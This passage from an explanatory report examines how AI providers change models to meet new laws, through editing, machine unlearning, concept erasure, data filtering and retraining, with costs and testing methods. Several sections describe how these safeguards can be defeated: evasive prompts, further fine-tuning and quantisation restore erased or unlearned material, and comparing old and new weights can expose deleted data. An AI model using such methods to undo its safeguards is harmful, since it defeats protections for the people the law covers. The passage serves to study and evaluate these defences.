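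Trained refusals are also hard to confine to one country, because a provider normally serves many countries with the same weights. The provider can instead train the model to follow country-specific rules in the system prompt, and edit only the prompt when a law changes, but the model doesn't always follow the prompt. If the model is open-weight, copies that people have already downloaded will keep refusing after the law is repealed, until somebody trains the refusal away or replaces the copy.

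## Can prohibited material be edited out of the weights?

A model trained to refuse a question usually still has the knowledge to answer it. Researchers have also tried to change that knowledge directly, without training a new model. Model editing replaces one fact with another. Machine unlearning tries to undo the effect of chosen training data, or to make the model worse at a chosen subject. Concept erasure stops an image generator from drawing a particular thing. These methods can change a model's outputs, but they often damage other knowledge too, and the unwanted material can come back when somebody compresses the model or trains it further.

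### How an edit changes one fact

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. In some layers, a large table of weights, called a matrix, works a little like a dictionary. When the numbers that represent "the United States" come in, the matrix returns numbers that help the model name the president. Researchers call the incoming numbers a key, *k*, and the outgoing ones a value, *v*.

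ROME, a method from 2022, rewrites one entry in this dictionary. Engineers find the layer that most affects the answer and search for a new value that makes the model give a different one. They then add a small change Δ to the matrix *W*, so that the old key leads to the new value:

(*W* + Δ)*k* = *v*

Many changes would satisfy this equation, so ROME picks the one that least disturbs what the matrix returns for a large sample of other keys. MEMIT, from 2023, handles thousands of facts together. In the notation of Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, it minimises

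λ₁‖(*W* + Δ)*K* − *V*‖² + λ₂‖(*W* + Δ)*K*₀ − *V*₀‖²

*K* and *V* are the keys and new values of the facts to change, while *K*₀ and *V*₀ belong to facts that should stay the same. The double bars measure the size of an error. A large λ₁ makes the edits more exact, and a large λ₂ better protects existing knowledge.

This kind of edit seems like a good way to correct the birthday that ChatGPT kept getting wrong, because the complaint concerned one person and one correct date. Editing methods succeed about 96% of the time on the benchmarks that researchers originally used.

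### Does the new fact hold up in use?

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected quiz questions that small language models had answered wrongly. They edited the right answers into the models one at a time and asked the questions again. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods corrected an average of only 38.5% of the mistakes.

The older benchmarks gave the models a lot of help. After each word a model produced, the researchers supplied the correct answer up to that point, so one mistake could not lead to another. They also cut off the model's answer at the length of the correct one. When Yang and colleagues let an edited model finish its answer to a question about April Fools' Day, it wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The older benchmarks would have counted only "April 1st" and passed the model.

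Results for individual methods varied widely around the average. ROME corrected 58.5% of the mistakes on that model and 69.1% on the newer Llama-3-8b, while a method called GRACE corrected under 2% on both. ROME's rate on Llama-3-8b fell from 69.1% to 57.0% when the researchers reworded the questions, and a provider can't control how its users phrase theirs.

An edit can also succeed without teaching the model what the new fact means. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, give the example of the actress Danielle Darrieux, whose mother tongue was French. After an edit to make it English, the model completed both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods they tested failed on such negated sentences in all four datasets. The models also tended to answer "English" after an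 edit based on the statement that her mother tongue was *not* English.

The edit seems to have linked her name to a word regardless of the rest of the sentence. This would be a serious problem for the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had called a murderer. If OpenAI edited in the statement that he did not murder his sons, the edit might strengthen the link between his name and murder.

### What happens after a thousand edits?

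A provider that accepted correction requests would have to edit its model continually. Yang and colleagues simulated this by making 1,000 edits, one after another. The average success rate fell to about 10%, and the models passed only 21% of the checks on unrelated knowledge. ROME, which had done well on single edits, succeeded on about 0.1%. A simpler method, which trains part of the model on the new answers, had the highest success rate, 40.5%, but it also badly damaged unrelated knowledge.

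The damage depends partly on whether the edits are made separately or together. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT and a later method, AlphaEdit, broke down after 2,000 successive edits, while a single batch of 10,000 edits still worked. Each separate edit changes the matrix only slightly, but the changes add up. The total change can grow in proportion to the number of edits in methods that ignore earlier edits, and more slowly in methods that take them into account.

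The proposed solution is a formula that updates the weights after each new edit to match the result of making all the edits in a single batch. It needs the original weights and a record of the keys edited so far. In theory, a provider could then add a correction every week without accumulating damage, although small rounding errors may build up. This solves the problem of making many edits, but it doesn't make a model handle the word "not" correctly. The comparison used CounterFact, the dataset that includes the Darrieux example, so a high success rate may still depend on the same shortcut.

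### Making a model forget text

Developers train a model by lowering its loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts the training text. The simplest unlearning method does the reverse. Engineers collect the text that the model should forget, called the forget set, and adjust the weights to raise the loss on it. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, describe this method, gradient ascent, with an equation that amounts to

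θ′ = θ + η*f*

Here θ stands for the weights, *f* is the direction of change that raises the loss on the forget set fastest, and η is the size of the step. The equation does nothing to protect other knowledge. Engineers therefore often add a retain set, made up of data the model should remember, and minimise the difference between the two losses:

*L*(retain) − λ*L*(forget)

The two aims can conflict, because text about a banned subject uses much the same grammar and general knowledge as any other text. A method called gradient surgery removes the conflicting part of each forgetting step. If *r* is the direction that raises the loss on the retain set, the engineers replace *f* with

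*f*′ = *f* − [(*r*·*f*)/(*r*·*r*)]*r*

The new direction is at right angles to *r*, so a very small step along it should barely affect the model's performance on the retain set. Larger steps can still harm that performance.

Other methods scramble the numbers inside the model. Suppose *h* stands for these internal numbers, *h*₀ for the same numbers in the original model, and *u* for a random target. A typical objective is to minimise

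‖*h*(forget) − *u*‖² + λ‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀(retain)‖²

The first part disrupts how the model processes text about the forbidden subject, and the second keeps its behavior on everything else unchanged.

*UCD* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson, 2025) tested several unlearning methods on BBC news articles, using a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. The scores in the table run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the model's text matches the original articles or the correct answers to questions about them.

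| Model | Wording of forgotten articles | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Knowledge of retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forgotten articles | 21.0 | 38.1 | 46.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Difference between the two losses | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Negative preference optimisation with a retain set | 1.0 | 28.8 | 34.3 |
| Two helper models, weights unchanged | 20.5 | 36.4 | 43.9 |

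The retrained model was not trained on the forgotten articles but still scored 38.1 on questions about them, because it could infer or guess part of the answers from other text. A successful unlearning method should come close to that score. Gradient ascent scored zero because it wrecked the model, which could no longer answer questions about the retained articles either. Negative preference optimisation, which treats the forgotten articles like answers that human raters rejected, did much less damage, but the resulting model still scored about a quarter lower than the retrained one on questions about the retained articles.

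The method in the last row came closest, but it does not change the weights. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained one small helper model on the forget set and another on the retain set. As the main model generates text, the system makes a word less likely if the first helper gives it a higher probability than the second does. A provider using this method has to keep a model trained on the text it is supposed to forget, so the method would be a poor response to an erasure order or to a ban on storage like the one in Munich.

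### What do unlearning benchmarks measure?

A low score on the forget set proves little by itself, because a broken model can also score zero. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) examined what several popular benchmarks count as success. The TOFU benchmark consists of questions about 200 invented authors. Its designers compare the treated model statistically with one retrained without the data on some of those authors, but several later studies dropped this comparison and only checked whether the model failed to repeat the answers.

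MUSE, the source of the BBC test, uses a retrained model to check for privacy leaks, but its memorisation tests just count lower scores as better. RWKU tests whether a model has lost knowledge about the real world, and WMDP uses multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Neither compares the result with a retrained model, so they can show how well a method suppresses answers but not whether it has removed the influence of any training data.

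Mandal and Gottwald looked for hidden traces by measuring how quickly a treated image generator relearned what it had forgotten. It relearned handwritten digits more slowly than a model retrained without the pictures, which suggests that the method had removed the information. It relearned photographs of faces faster than the retrained model, so the weights still held some of the information even though the generator had stopped producing such faces. In *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025) likewise found that they could distinguish retrained image classifiers from ones treated with several unlearning methods.

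### Erasing a subject from an image generator

Many image generators start with random noise and remove a little of it at each step, while the user's prompt steers the result. Suppose a provider wants to stop one from drawing guns. If ε₀ is the noise that the original model predicts, engineers can calculate a new target:

ε* = ε₀(no prompt) − λ[ε₀("gun") − ε₀(no prompt)]

The part in square brackets is the difference that the word "gun" makes to the model's prediction. The original model uses this difference to steer the picture towards a gun, and the target reverses it. Engineers then train the model until its prediction for "gun" matches ε*, so that the word steers the picture away from guns. Other methods weaken the weights that connect words to parts of the picture, or calculate new weights directly, much as MEMIT does.

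Erasing one subject from an image model can also erase related subjects, and a differently worded prompt can bring the erased one back. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) documents both problems and cases where attributes such as colour or material leak. When the researchers erased a whole group of objects at once, the models still drew things that looked like couches and bears. Erasing the objects one after another worked better, and none of the models then drew a teddy bear, though two still drew something like a couch. In the tests on facts in language models, a single batch had worked better, so a provider can't assume that a procedure that works for text will also work for pictures.

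A legal category also doesn't always match something a model can forget. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested the erasure of nudity by generating 4,703 pictures and counting exposed body parts. Their categories included armpits and bellies, which the EU ban on intimate images would hardly treat as intimate. The ban also depends on consent, and a model can't selectively forget how to draw the people who haven't consented.

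### How much comes back after ordinary changes?

Li and colleagues erased guns from an image generator, then trained it further on four photographs of a particular dog so that it could draw that dog. Hobbyists and businesses often customise models this way. The table shows how often the model drew guns before and after this further training, both for ordinary prompts and for prompts that a program had generated to get round the erasure.

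| Erasure method | Ordinary prompts, before | Ordinary prompts, after | Evasive prompts, before | Evasive prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 36% | 48% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 10% | 48% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

Results for a second kind of evasive prompt were more mixed, and for ESD the success rate fell from 47% to 24%. But with two methods that had almost or completely stopped guns from appearing in response to ordinary prompts, guns now appeared in 14% to 24% of cases, though nobody had tried to bring them back.

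SHACE is Li and colleagues' own method. They noticed that further training changes some parts of an image model much less than others, and that these stable parts drift back towards their original behaviour afterwards. SHACE therefore leaves them alone and erases the material by changing other parts. Without this precaution, the dog training raised the success rate of ordinary prompts from 0% to 34%, instead of to 6%. The tests used versions of Stable Diffusion up to 2.0, which are now old. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor similar methods can guarantee that the erasure will last if somebody deliberately trains the model on pictures of guns.

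Language models have the same weakness. Bogen and colleagues mention research in which a model that had unlearned information about biological hazards regained it after further training on harmless, unrelated text.

Compression can undo unlearning without any further training. To save memory, developers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which is called quantisation. A weight stored in 4 bits can take only 16 different values. If neighbouring values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.53, both round to 0.5, and the change disappears. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that quantisation restored more than 80% of the unlearned knowledge in some settings. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) also found that its models generally retained more of the unlearned material at 4 bits than at 8.

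Researchers have made some progress on this problem. The method in *QUAIL* makes the changes large enough to survive rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested another method on the news articles and books in MUSE. After 4-bit compression, the model's score for recalling the wording of the forgotten news articles rose from 1.1 to 5.8, and its score for knowledge of their content from 19.4 to 28.8. The model therefore recovered little of the articles' exact wording but a fair amount of what they were about. Neither score rose for the books.

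These results matter for the Munich judgments on memorised songs. If a provider used unlearning to remove the lyrics of "Daddy Cool" and GEMA recovered them by compressing the model, the provider would struggle to argue that the weights no longer contained the song. If the lyrics returned only after someone had trained the model on lyrics from the same album, the provider could argue that the training had put them there.

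### Why this matters most for open-weight models

A provider that runs its own model decides whether to compress it or train it further, and can repeat its tests after each change. If the unlearning fails, a filter may still catch the output, so neither the unlearning nor the filter has to work perfectly.

In a downloaded copy, the change to the weights has to work without that second layer. Users also routinely undo the change when they compress models to fit on a home computer or train them on their own pictures or documents, often without knowing that the developer removed anything. Li and colleagues therefore want developers to check safety again after compression or further training, but developers can't do this for downloaded copies.

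Publishing a corrected version can also expose the deleted data. Brimhall and colleagues describe earlier research showing that someone with both the original and the unlearned weights can recover some of it by comparing them. If a developer removes one person's information from an open-weight model while the old version is still in circulation, the correction may reveal what that person wanted to hide. A hosted provider can avoid this by keeping both sets of weights private.

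### What can the law expect from these methods?

Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance. Engineers can't look up a person in the weights as they would in a database, so they have to decide which training examples count as that person's data. If a woman asks a company to remove her photographs, it must decide whether to include family pictures, and perhaps a stranger's holiday picture with her in the background. A narrow selection leaves traces of her in the model, and widening it removes material that has little to do with her.

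Removing private information from the training data may not keep it out of the outputs. Suppose a company retrains a model without a patient's records. The model has still learned about many similar people, so a user who types in the patient's age and address may get a correct guess about her illness. Users can also paste the removed information into a prompt, and the model can then reason about it.

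Suppression has limits too, because whether an output does harm often depends on who uses it and what they already know. Someone could work out the formulas of toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, but a model with that chemistry removed would be of little use to students. An otherwise harmless answer about one reaction might supply the last step to someone who knows all the others. Bogen and colleagues compare the hope for a model that can do everything except one forbidden thing to the old hope for a computer that runs every program except the harmful ones.

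They conclude that judges and regulators should ask whether a provider took reasonable steps rather than expect perfect results. EU law offers some support. In a 2019 case about Google's search results, the Court of Justice accepted measures that "seriously discourage" people in the EU from finding certain links by searching for a name. Google did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. But that case concerned a search engine, and reasonable efforts to hide a song would not satisfy the Munich court's ban on storing it.

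Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) are more hopeful in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, because they look at duties that don't require proof of removal. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy. If mislabelled scans have made a medical system less accurate, its provider could unlearn them and measure whether the diagnoses improve. It wouldn't matter if some trace of the scans stayed in the weights.

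Marino and colleagues also see uses for unlearning in reducing bias, protecting confidential training data, repairing models sabotaged with planted examples, preventing dangerous outputs, and complying with copyright law. They note that unlearning can only remove what a model has learned, so it can't fix a bias that comes from missing data, and that most current methods fail against planted examples. If a developer trained on works whose owners had opted out, they assume that unlearning comes too late to cure the violation, though it may still prevent copies from appearing in outputs. To protect confidential data, they prefer adding carefully measured noise during training, which limits how much the model can learn from any one example.

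The two papers agree on most of the technical limits, and Marino and colleagues cite the other paper for several of them. Their case is strongest where the law sets a performance standard that a provider can measure directly, and it offers little help to a person who wants her data removed from the weights.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "unlearning" itself. Bogen and colleagues use it broadly enough to include filters, while Marino and colleagues limit it to changes in the weights. Yoon and colleagues want to limit it much further. For them, a method counts as unlearning only if it starts from an exact list of training data and produces a model that is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without that data. They would give the other methods different names, which also makes clear how much a provider can claim for each:

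| Name | What the provider does | What the provider can claim if its tests succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine unlearning | Removes the influence of listed training data | The model behaves as if it had never seen the data |
| Suppression | Makes certain words or answers less likely | The model rarely produces them for the tested prompts |
| Obfuscation | Scrambles the model's internal numbers | The model is unreliable on the subject |
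| Editing | Replaces one association with another | The model gives the new answer to the tested questions |
| Refusal | Trains the model to decline | The model declines the tested requests |
| Inference-time intervention | Filters or adjusts outputs, leaving the weights unchanged | The running system withholds the material |

Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer that, without permission, trained a model on another company's worked solutions to math problems. The developer could teach the model to fail on exactly those problems, and many benchmarks would count this as forgetting. But if the solutions also made the model better at mathematics in general, the developer would still benefit from them. Under the strict definition, the model may keep only as much of that skill as it would have had without the solutions.

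### Preparing a model to forget

Developers could also make later unlearning easier while they are still training the model. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ready2Unlearn*, divide the training data into material that someone may later withdraw, such as users' posts, and material that will probably stay, such as Wikipedia. During training, they repeatedly simulate a forgetting step and look at its effects. If θ stands for the current weights and θ′ for the weights after the simulated step, they minimise

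−*L*(θ′; forget) + λ₁*L*(θ′; retain) + λ₂*L*(θ′; similar) + λ₃*L*(θ; all)

The first term rewards the model for forgetting quickly, and the second for keeping its other knowledge. The third uses data that resemble the forget set to teach the model to forget what is distinctive about a document but keep the general style. The last term keeps the model useful in the meantime.

In tests on small image classifiers, a prepared model's accuracy on the material it was forgetting had dropped to 50% when other models were still at about 75%. Duan and colleagues also tried the method on language models with up to 3 billion weights, using emails from the energy company Enron. After unlearning, they trained the models on similar emails, and the prepared models regained less of the forgotten emails. In one example, the unlearning had concentrated on details such as a login name and password.

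The method requires extra computation, works only with gradient ascent, and has not been tested on a model close to the size of a commercial chatbot. It can't help with models already trained. Developers also have to predict which data people or legislators will object to. They may well guess that users will ask to have their posts removed, but they would have had more trouble predicting in 2023 that a German court would object to the lyrics of particular songs.

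## When is retraining from scratch needed, and what does it cost?

Unlearning starts from a model that has already learned from the unwanted data, so some doubt always remains about how much of the data's influence is left. Retraining from scratch avoids that doubt because the new model is never trained on the data. The developer deletes the data from the training set and starts training again from random weights.

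Few legal rules require retraining from scratch. But a provider does need a new model if an order covers every model built with unlawful data, as in the Everalbum settlement, or if the provider must guarantee that particular data had no influence on the weights.

### What does retraining guarantee?

The guarantee holds only if nothing carries over from the old model. Bogen and colleagues point out that the developer has to discard all the earlier training, including everything useful the model learned from other people's data. The developer can't start from the old weights to save time, and presumably can't train the new model on text the old one generated, since that text may pass on some of what the old model learned from the deleted data.

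As the Mickey Mouse example showed, retraining does not guarantee anything about a model's outputs. A retrained model can still infer deleted facts from related material. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) compares a model trained on Wikipedia with one retrained without certain articles. For some facts that appeared in only one of the deleted articles, the retrained model still gave the correct answer a higher probability than plausible wrong ones.

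A fact is more likely to survive retraining if it also appears elsewhere in the training data. Suppose a newspaper gets its investigation into a polluting factory removed from the data. If only that article named the whistleblowers, the retrained model should not be able to name them. If three other websites repeated the names, the developer has to find and delete those pages too.

### Could the developer retrain only part of the model?

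In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"), a method that requires less computation than retraining from scratch. The developer divides the training data into separate shards and trains one model on each. The system usually returns the most common answer among the models. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. Each shard is also divided into slices, and the developer saves a copy of the model before adding each slice, so retraining can start from the last copy saved before the example was added.

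The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If *K* requests fall at random on *S* shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

*S*[1 − (1 − 1/*S*)ᴷ]

With 20 shards, 8 requests affect about 7 shards, but 60 requests affect about 19. This fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding saves time only when the number of requests is less than three times the number of shards.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder test with photographs of many kinds of object, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by over 19 points. Starting each model from one already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about 2 points.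 Starting from a trained model wouldn't help the developer of a large language model much, because that initial training is the expensive part the developer wants to avoid repeating.

SISA's reliance on voting is another obstacle for generative models. A majority vote among 20 models can decide whether a photograph shows a cat, but it can't combine 20 different essays into one. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) adapted SISA to generate artificial database records by collecting some from each model, which works for a table but not for a single answer to a question. A chatbot could average the models' predictions for each next word, but it would have to run all 20 models to write one sentence, and each model would have learned from only a twentieth of the data.

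Combining the models' weights into a single model would avoid running them all. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) notes that merging methods tend to perform worse as the number of models grows. The paper deals with data used in further training, which is much easier to delete. If a company added the unwanted data only in last month's update, it can go back to the version before the update and redo the update without that data.

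SISA also has to be planned from the beginning, so it can't help with models already in use. The same is true of the newer design that Ghosal and colleagues tested. Their model has a shared group of artificial neurons, the small units that make up the network, that is always active. Each layer also has a pool of 8,000 other neurons, from which each article activates its own selection of 100. Knowledge found in many articles tends to be stored in the shared group, while details found in only one tend to be stored in that article's selection. To make the model forget an article, the developer stops using that article's selection.

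Ghosal and colleagues built a model with a billion weights this way and treated each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as a separate source. Switching off an article's neurons had much the same effect as retraining without the article. But the shared neurons were also active while the model learned from that article, so the method can't guarantee that they retained nothing from it. An order like the one against Everalbum would probably still cover the model.

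### What does a new model cost?

The main cost is computing. Developers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert this number into money with a formula that amounts to

cost = operations ÷ (operations per second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Suppose training a new model takes 10²⁵ operations, each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and an hour on one chip costs $2. The run takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. On 10,000 chips, it takes about 29 days.

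A further-training run of 10²¹ operations, for example to teach the current model to refuse a new kind of request, takes about 700 chip-hours and costs $1,400. With 100 chips, it takes seven hours. Retraining from scratch costs 10,000 times as much in this example.

The assumed speed is rather optimistic. It is about 40% of the theoretical maximum of the chips Denain and Wu consider, while they assume that companies achieve 15% to 35%. With those speeds and their chip prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour, the same model costs between $12 million and $56 million.

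Training many leading models takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates 3.4 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The highest estimate in Epoch AI's database is about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data. The table uses the same speed and price for all of them.

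| Training run | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | 10²¹ | 700 | $1,400 | 4 minutes |
| New model in the example | 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | $14 million | 29 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 24 million | $47 million | 98 days |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 69 million | $139 million | 289 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 653 million | $1.3 billion | 7.4 years |

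Developers of the largest models use far more than 10,000 chips, and newer chips are faster, so training a replacement for GPT-6 Astra would take less than seven years. The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet matches Anthropic's comments that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but Epoch AI based its estimate on those comments, so the match doesn't confirm the figure.

The largest companies can afford such a run. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a $139 million run would be about 1.4% of that quarter's spending. The Chinese developer MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development in a year, so the same run would use almost all of that budget.

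The sum covers only the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up only 10% to 23% of research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to other work, such as experiments, generating artificial training data and training models the companies never released. A company that repeats a known method with slightly less data can skip many of the experiments, so multiplying the final run's cost by five or ten would probably overestimate the total.

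Before retraining from scratch, engineers have to find the unwanted data and every copy of it. The new model has none of the old one's refusal training, so they must repeat that and then rerun all the safety tests. Business customers then need time to check that their products work with the new model, and the provider has to run both models until they have switched. With the notice periods of two to six months described earlier, a project with a 29-day training run could easily take most of a year.

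### Does leaving out the data work?

Retraining is worth the money only if the new model lacks what the law prohibits. The best evidence that this can work comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025). O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary data and others on data without texts about biology relevant to weapons.

A program first searched the documents for suspicious terms and flagged about 8% of them. In the strict version, the researchers dropped every flagged document. In the milder version, they used a classifier to re-examine the flagged documents for the last stage of training and kept about half. The classifier added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

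The filtered models did much worse on questions about the forbidden subject and about as well as before on everything else. They still resisted learning the missing material after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of it, whereas a few hundred steps had undone earlier safeguards added after training. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either.

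Those 10,000 steps took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost less than $100 at $2 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material would be a bigger obstacle for an attacker, since their own material came from a collection on which experts had spent over $200,000. The filtered models could also answer questions when the relevant scientific text was in the prompt, so a chatbot with web search would still need other safeguards.

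In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. If an article about growing vegetables mentions salmonella, their filter can hide the medical passage and keep the rest. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had the same effect as a roughly 30-fold reduction in computing power.

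The researchers also compared filtering with an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal numbers. Filtering was harder to undo: the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much further training as the unlearned model to recover its medical ability, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much.

A model can learn to recognise questions it should refuse even if it knows nothing about the subject. After refusal training, the model trained with hidden words refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, and hardly ever refused ordinary questions. The model trained without whole documents, however, refused medical and ordinary questions almost equally often.

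Neither study tested filtering on a model the size of a commercial chatbot. Filtering also suits some rules better than others. It could remove a song lyric quoted in a concert review while keeping the rest of the review. But O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in few documents, and not for general tendencies such as insulting people, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

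### Stable Diffusion 2 and the LAION dataset

Filtering pictures has been less successful. In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on part of LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion captioned pictures. The German non-profit LAION had scored the pictures by how likely they were to be unsuitable for work, and Stability left out those with high scores.

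The filter was so strict that it also removed many harmless pictures of people, and users complained that the model drew people badly. Two weeks later Stability released version 2.1, which it had trained further on a less strictly filtered set. It could loosen the filter this quickly because it only had to train the existing model on more pictures, whereas tightening the filter would have meant retraining from scratch. The strict filter had not fully worked either, since researchers later showed that Stable Diffusion 2 models could still produce sexually explicit pictures, as Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*.

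LAION had also tried to remove child sexual abuse material from its list of image links, using keywords and digital fingerprints of known images. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list still contained links to more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024, after child protection organisations helped it identify 2,236 links to remove. Developers could train new models on the cleaned version, but its release did not change models already trained on the old one.

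Even if a developer deleted every abuse image from the training data, an image generator could still produce new ones by combining things it has learned separately. Child safety organisations therefore recommend keeping all pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. Creţu and colleagues tested how well a developer could remove pictures of children. They measured the effect using a harmless subject, children wearing glasses. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the pictures, which would leave 6 million in a dataset with 100 million pictures of children.

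They concluded that this filtering gives hosted models limited protection and open-weight models none, since users can train a downloaded model on the missing subject. The filtering also made the models worse at drawing playgrounds, and at drawing young women when the prompt asked for a "woman" or "mother".

### Can a provider wait for the next model?

Developers train new models regularly, so a provider could collect deletion requests and leave all the affected data out of the next training run, though each person would have to wait for the new model. If 10,000 people ask for deletion before a $14 million run, the run costs $1,400 per request, and the provider would have paid for most of it anyway.

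Suppose the company starts a new model every six months, needs four months to train and test it, and gives customers two months to switch. A request then waits an average of three months for the next training run and another six until the old model is gone, for a total of nine months on average and a year at most. Under Article 12 of the GDPR, a company normally has one month to tell people what it has done about a request, and can extend this by two months if requests are complex or numerous.

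More frequent releases don't necessarily shorten the wait, because a new version may be built on an old base. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) distinguishes two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes second, it learns to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. A company can repeat only the second stage and release the result as a new model, but that model still contains anything the base learned from the deleted data.

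Anthropic seems to have improved a model without retraining it from scratch. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were released over about eight months, and their scores on an index of general ability rose from 130 to 140. Their pretraining losses were almost the same, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). This suggests, but doesn't prove, that all three used the same base model. A customer who moved from the first to the third may therefore have gained a much better model that was still trained on all of the original data.

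Providers do train new base models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 had a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors. But a provider that wants to rely on its next model for compliance would have to say which releases use a new base model and when it finalized the training data for each. In the meantime, it can suppress the material with a filter and delete it from its stored datasets so that later base models don't learn from it.

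Waiting for a replacement before withdrawing a model is most realistic when the other side agrees. Under its settlement with Warner, Suno could keep its existing models until the licensed ones were ready. A court or regulator that finds a model unlawful may not allow the same delay, and the company would then have to withdraw the model before it had a replacement.

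## How can a provider show that an updated system complies?

After updating a system, a provider may have to convince an authority that the update works. Under Recital 12 of the EU's 2026 amendment, safeguards against intimate images must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. The European Parliament and Council prescribed no test or pass mark, so each provider has to design its own test and be ready to defend it. The obvious test is to compare the system before and after the update.

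### Testing the old and new versions side by side

Suppose the provider of an image editor has added a filter and more refusal training to stop users from digitally undressing people in photographs. Its engineers keep the old version on a private server and send the same requests to it and the new version.

| Requests | Example | Result the provider wants |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Undress the person in a photograph, asked plainly and in wordings meant to get past the filter | Far fewer successes than before |
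| Lawful but similar | Change a winter coat to a summer dress, or draw a nude cartoon | No more false blocks than before |
| Unrelated | Remove a parked car from a street scene | Pictures as good as before |
| The same requests in other languages | All of the above in Polish or Maltese | Much the same results as in English |

Testing whether an image editor refuses prohibited requests requires photographs of people. Volunteers can supply them, since the ban doesn't cover pictures made with explicit consent. If the testers don't mention the consent in their requests, the editor receives the same requests that an abuser would send.

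Testers also have to repeat each request, because many image generators start from random noise and a request that fails nine times can succeed on the tenth. Testers should also try every way users can reach the system. xAI's first restrictions on Grok, for example, covered its public account but not its separate app.

### What does a clean result prove?

Suppose the testers make 3,000 prohibited attempts on the new version and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which a clean result would be only 5% likely:

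(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 3,000 attempts, *p* is about 0.1%. This value is called the upper 95% bound, and for large tests it is roughly 3 divided by *n*. The table shows what the bound would mean for a service that receives 1,000 prohibited attempts a day.

| Attempts without a success | Upper 95% bound | Prohibited pictures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
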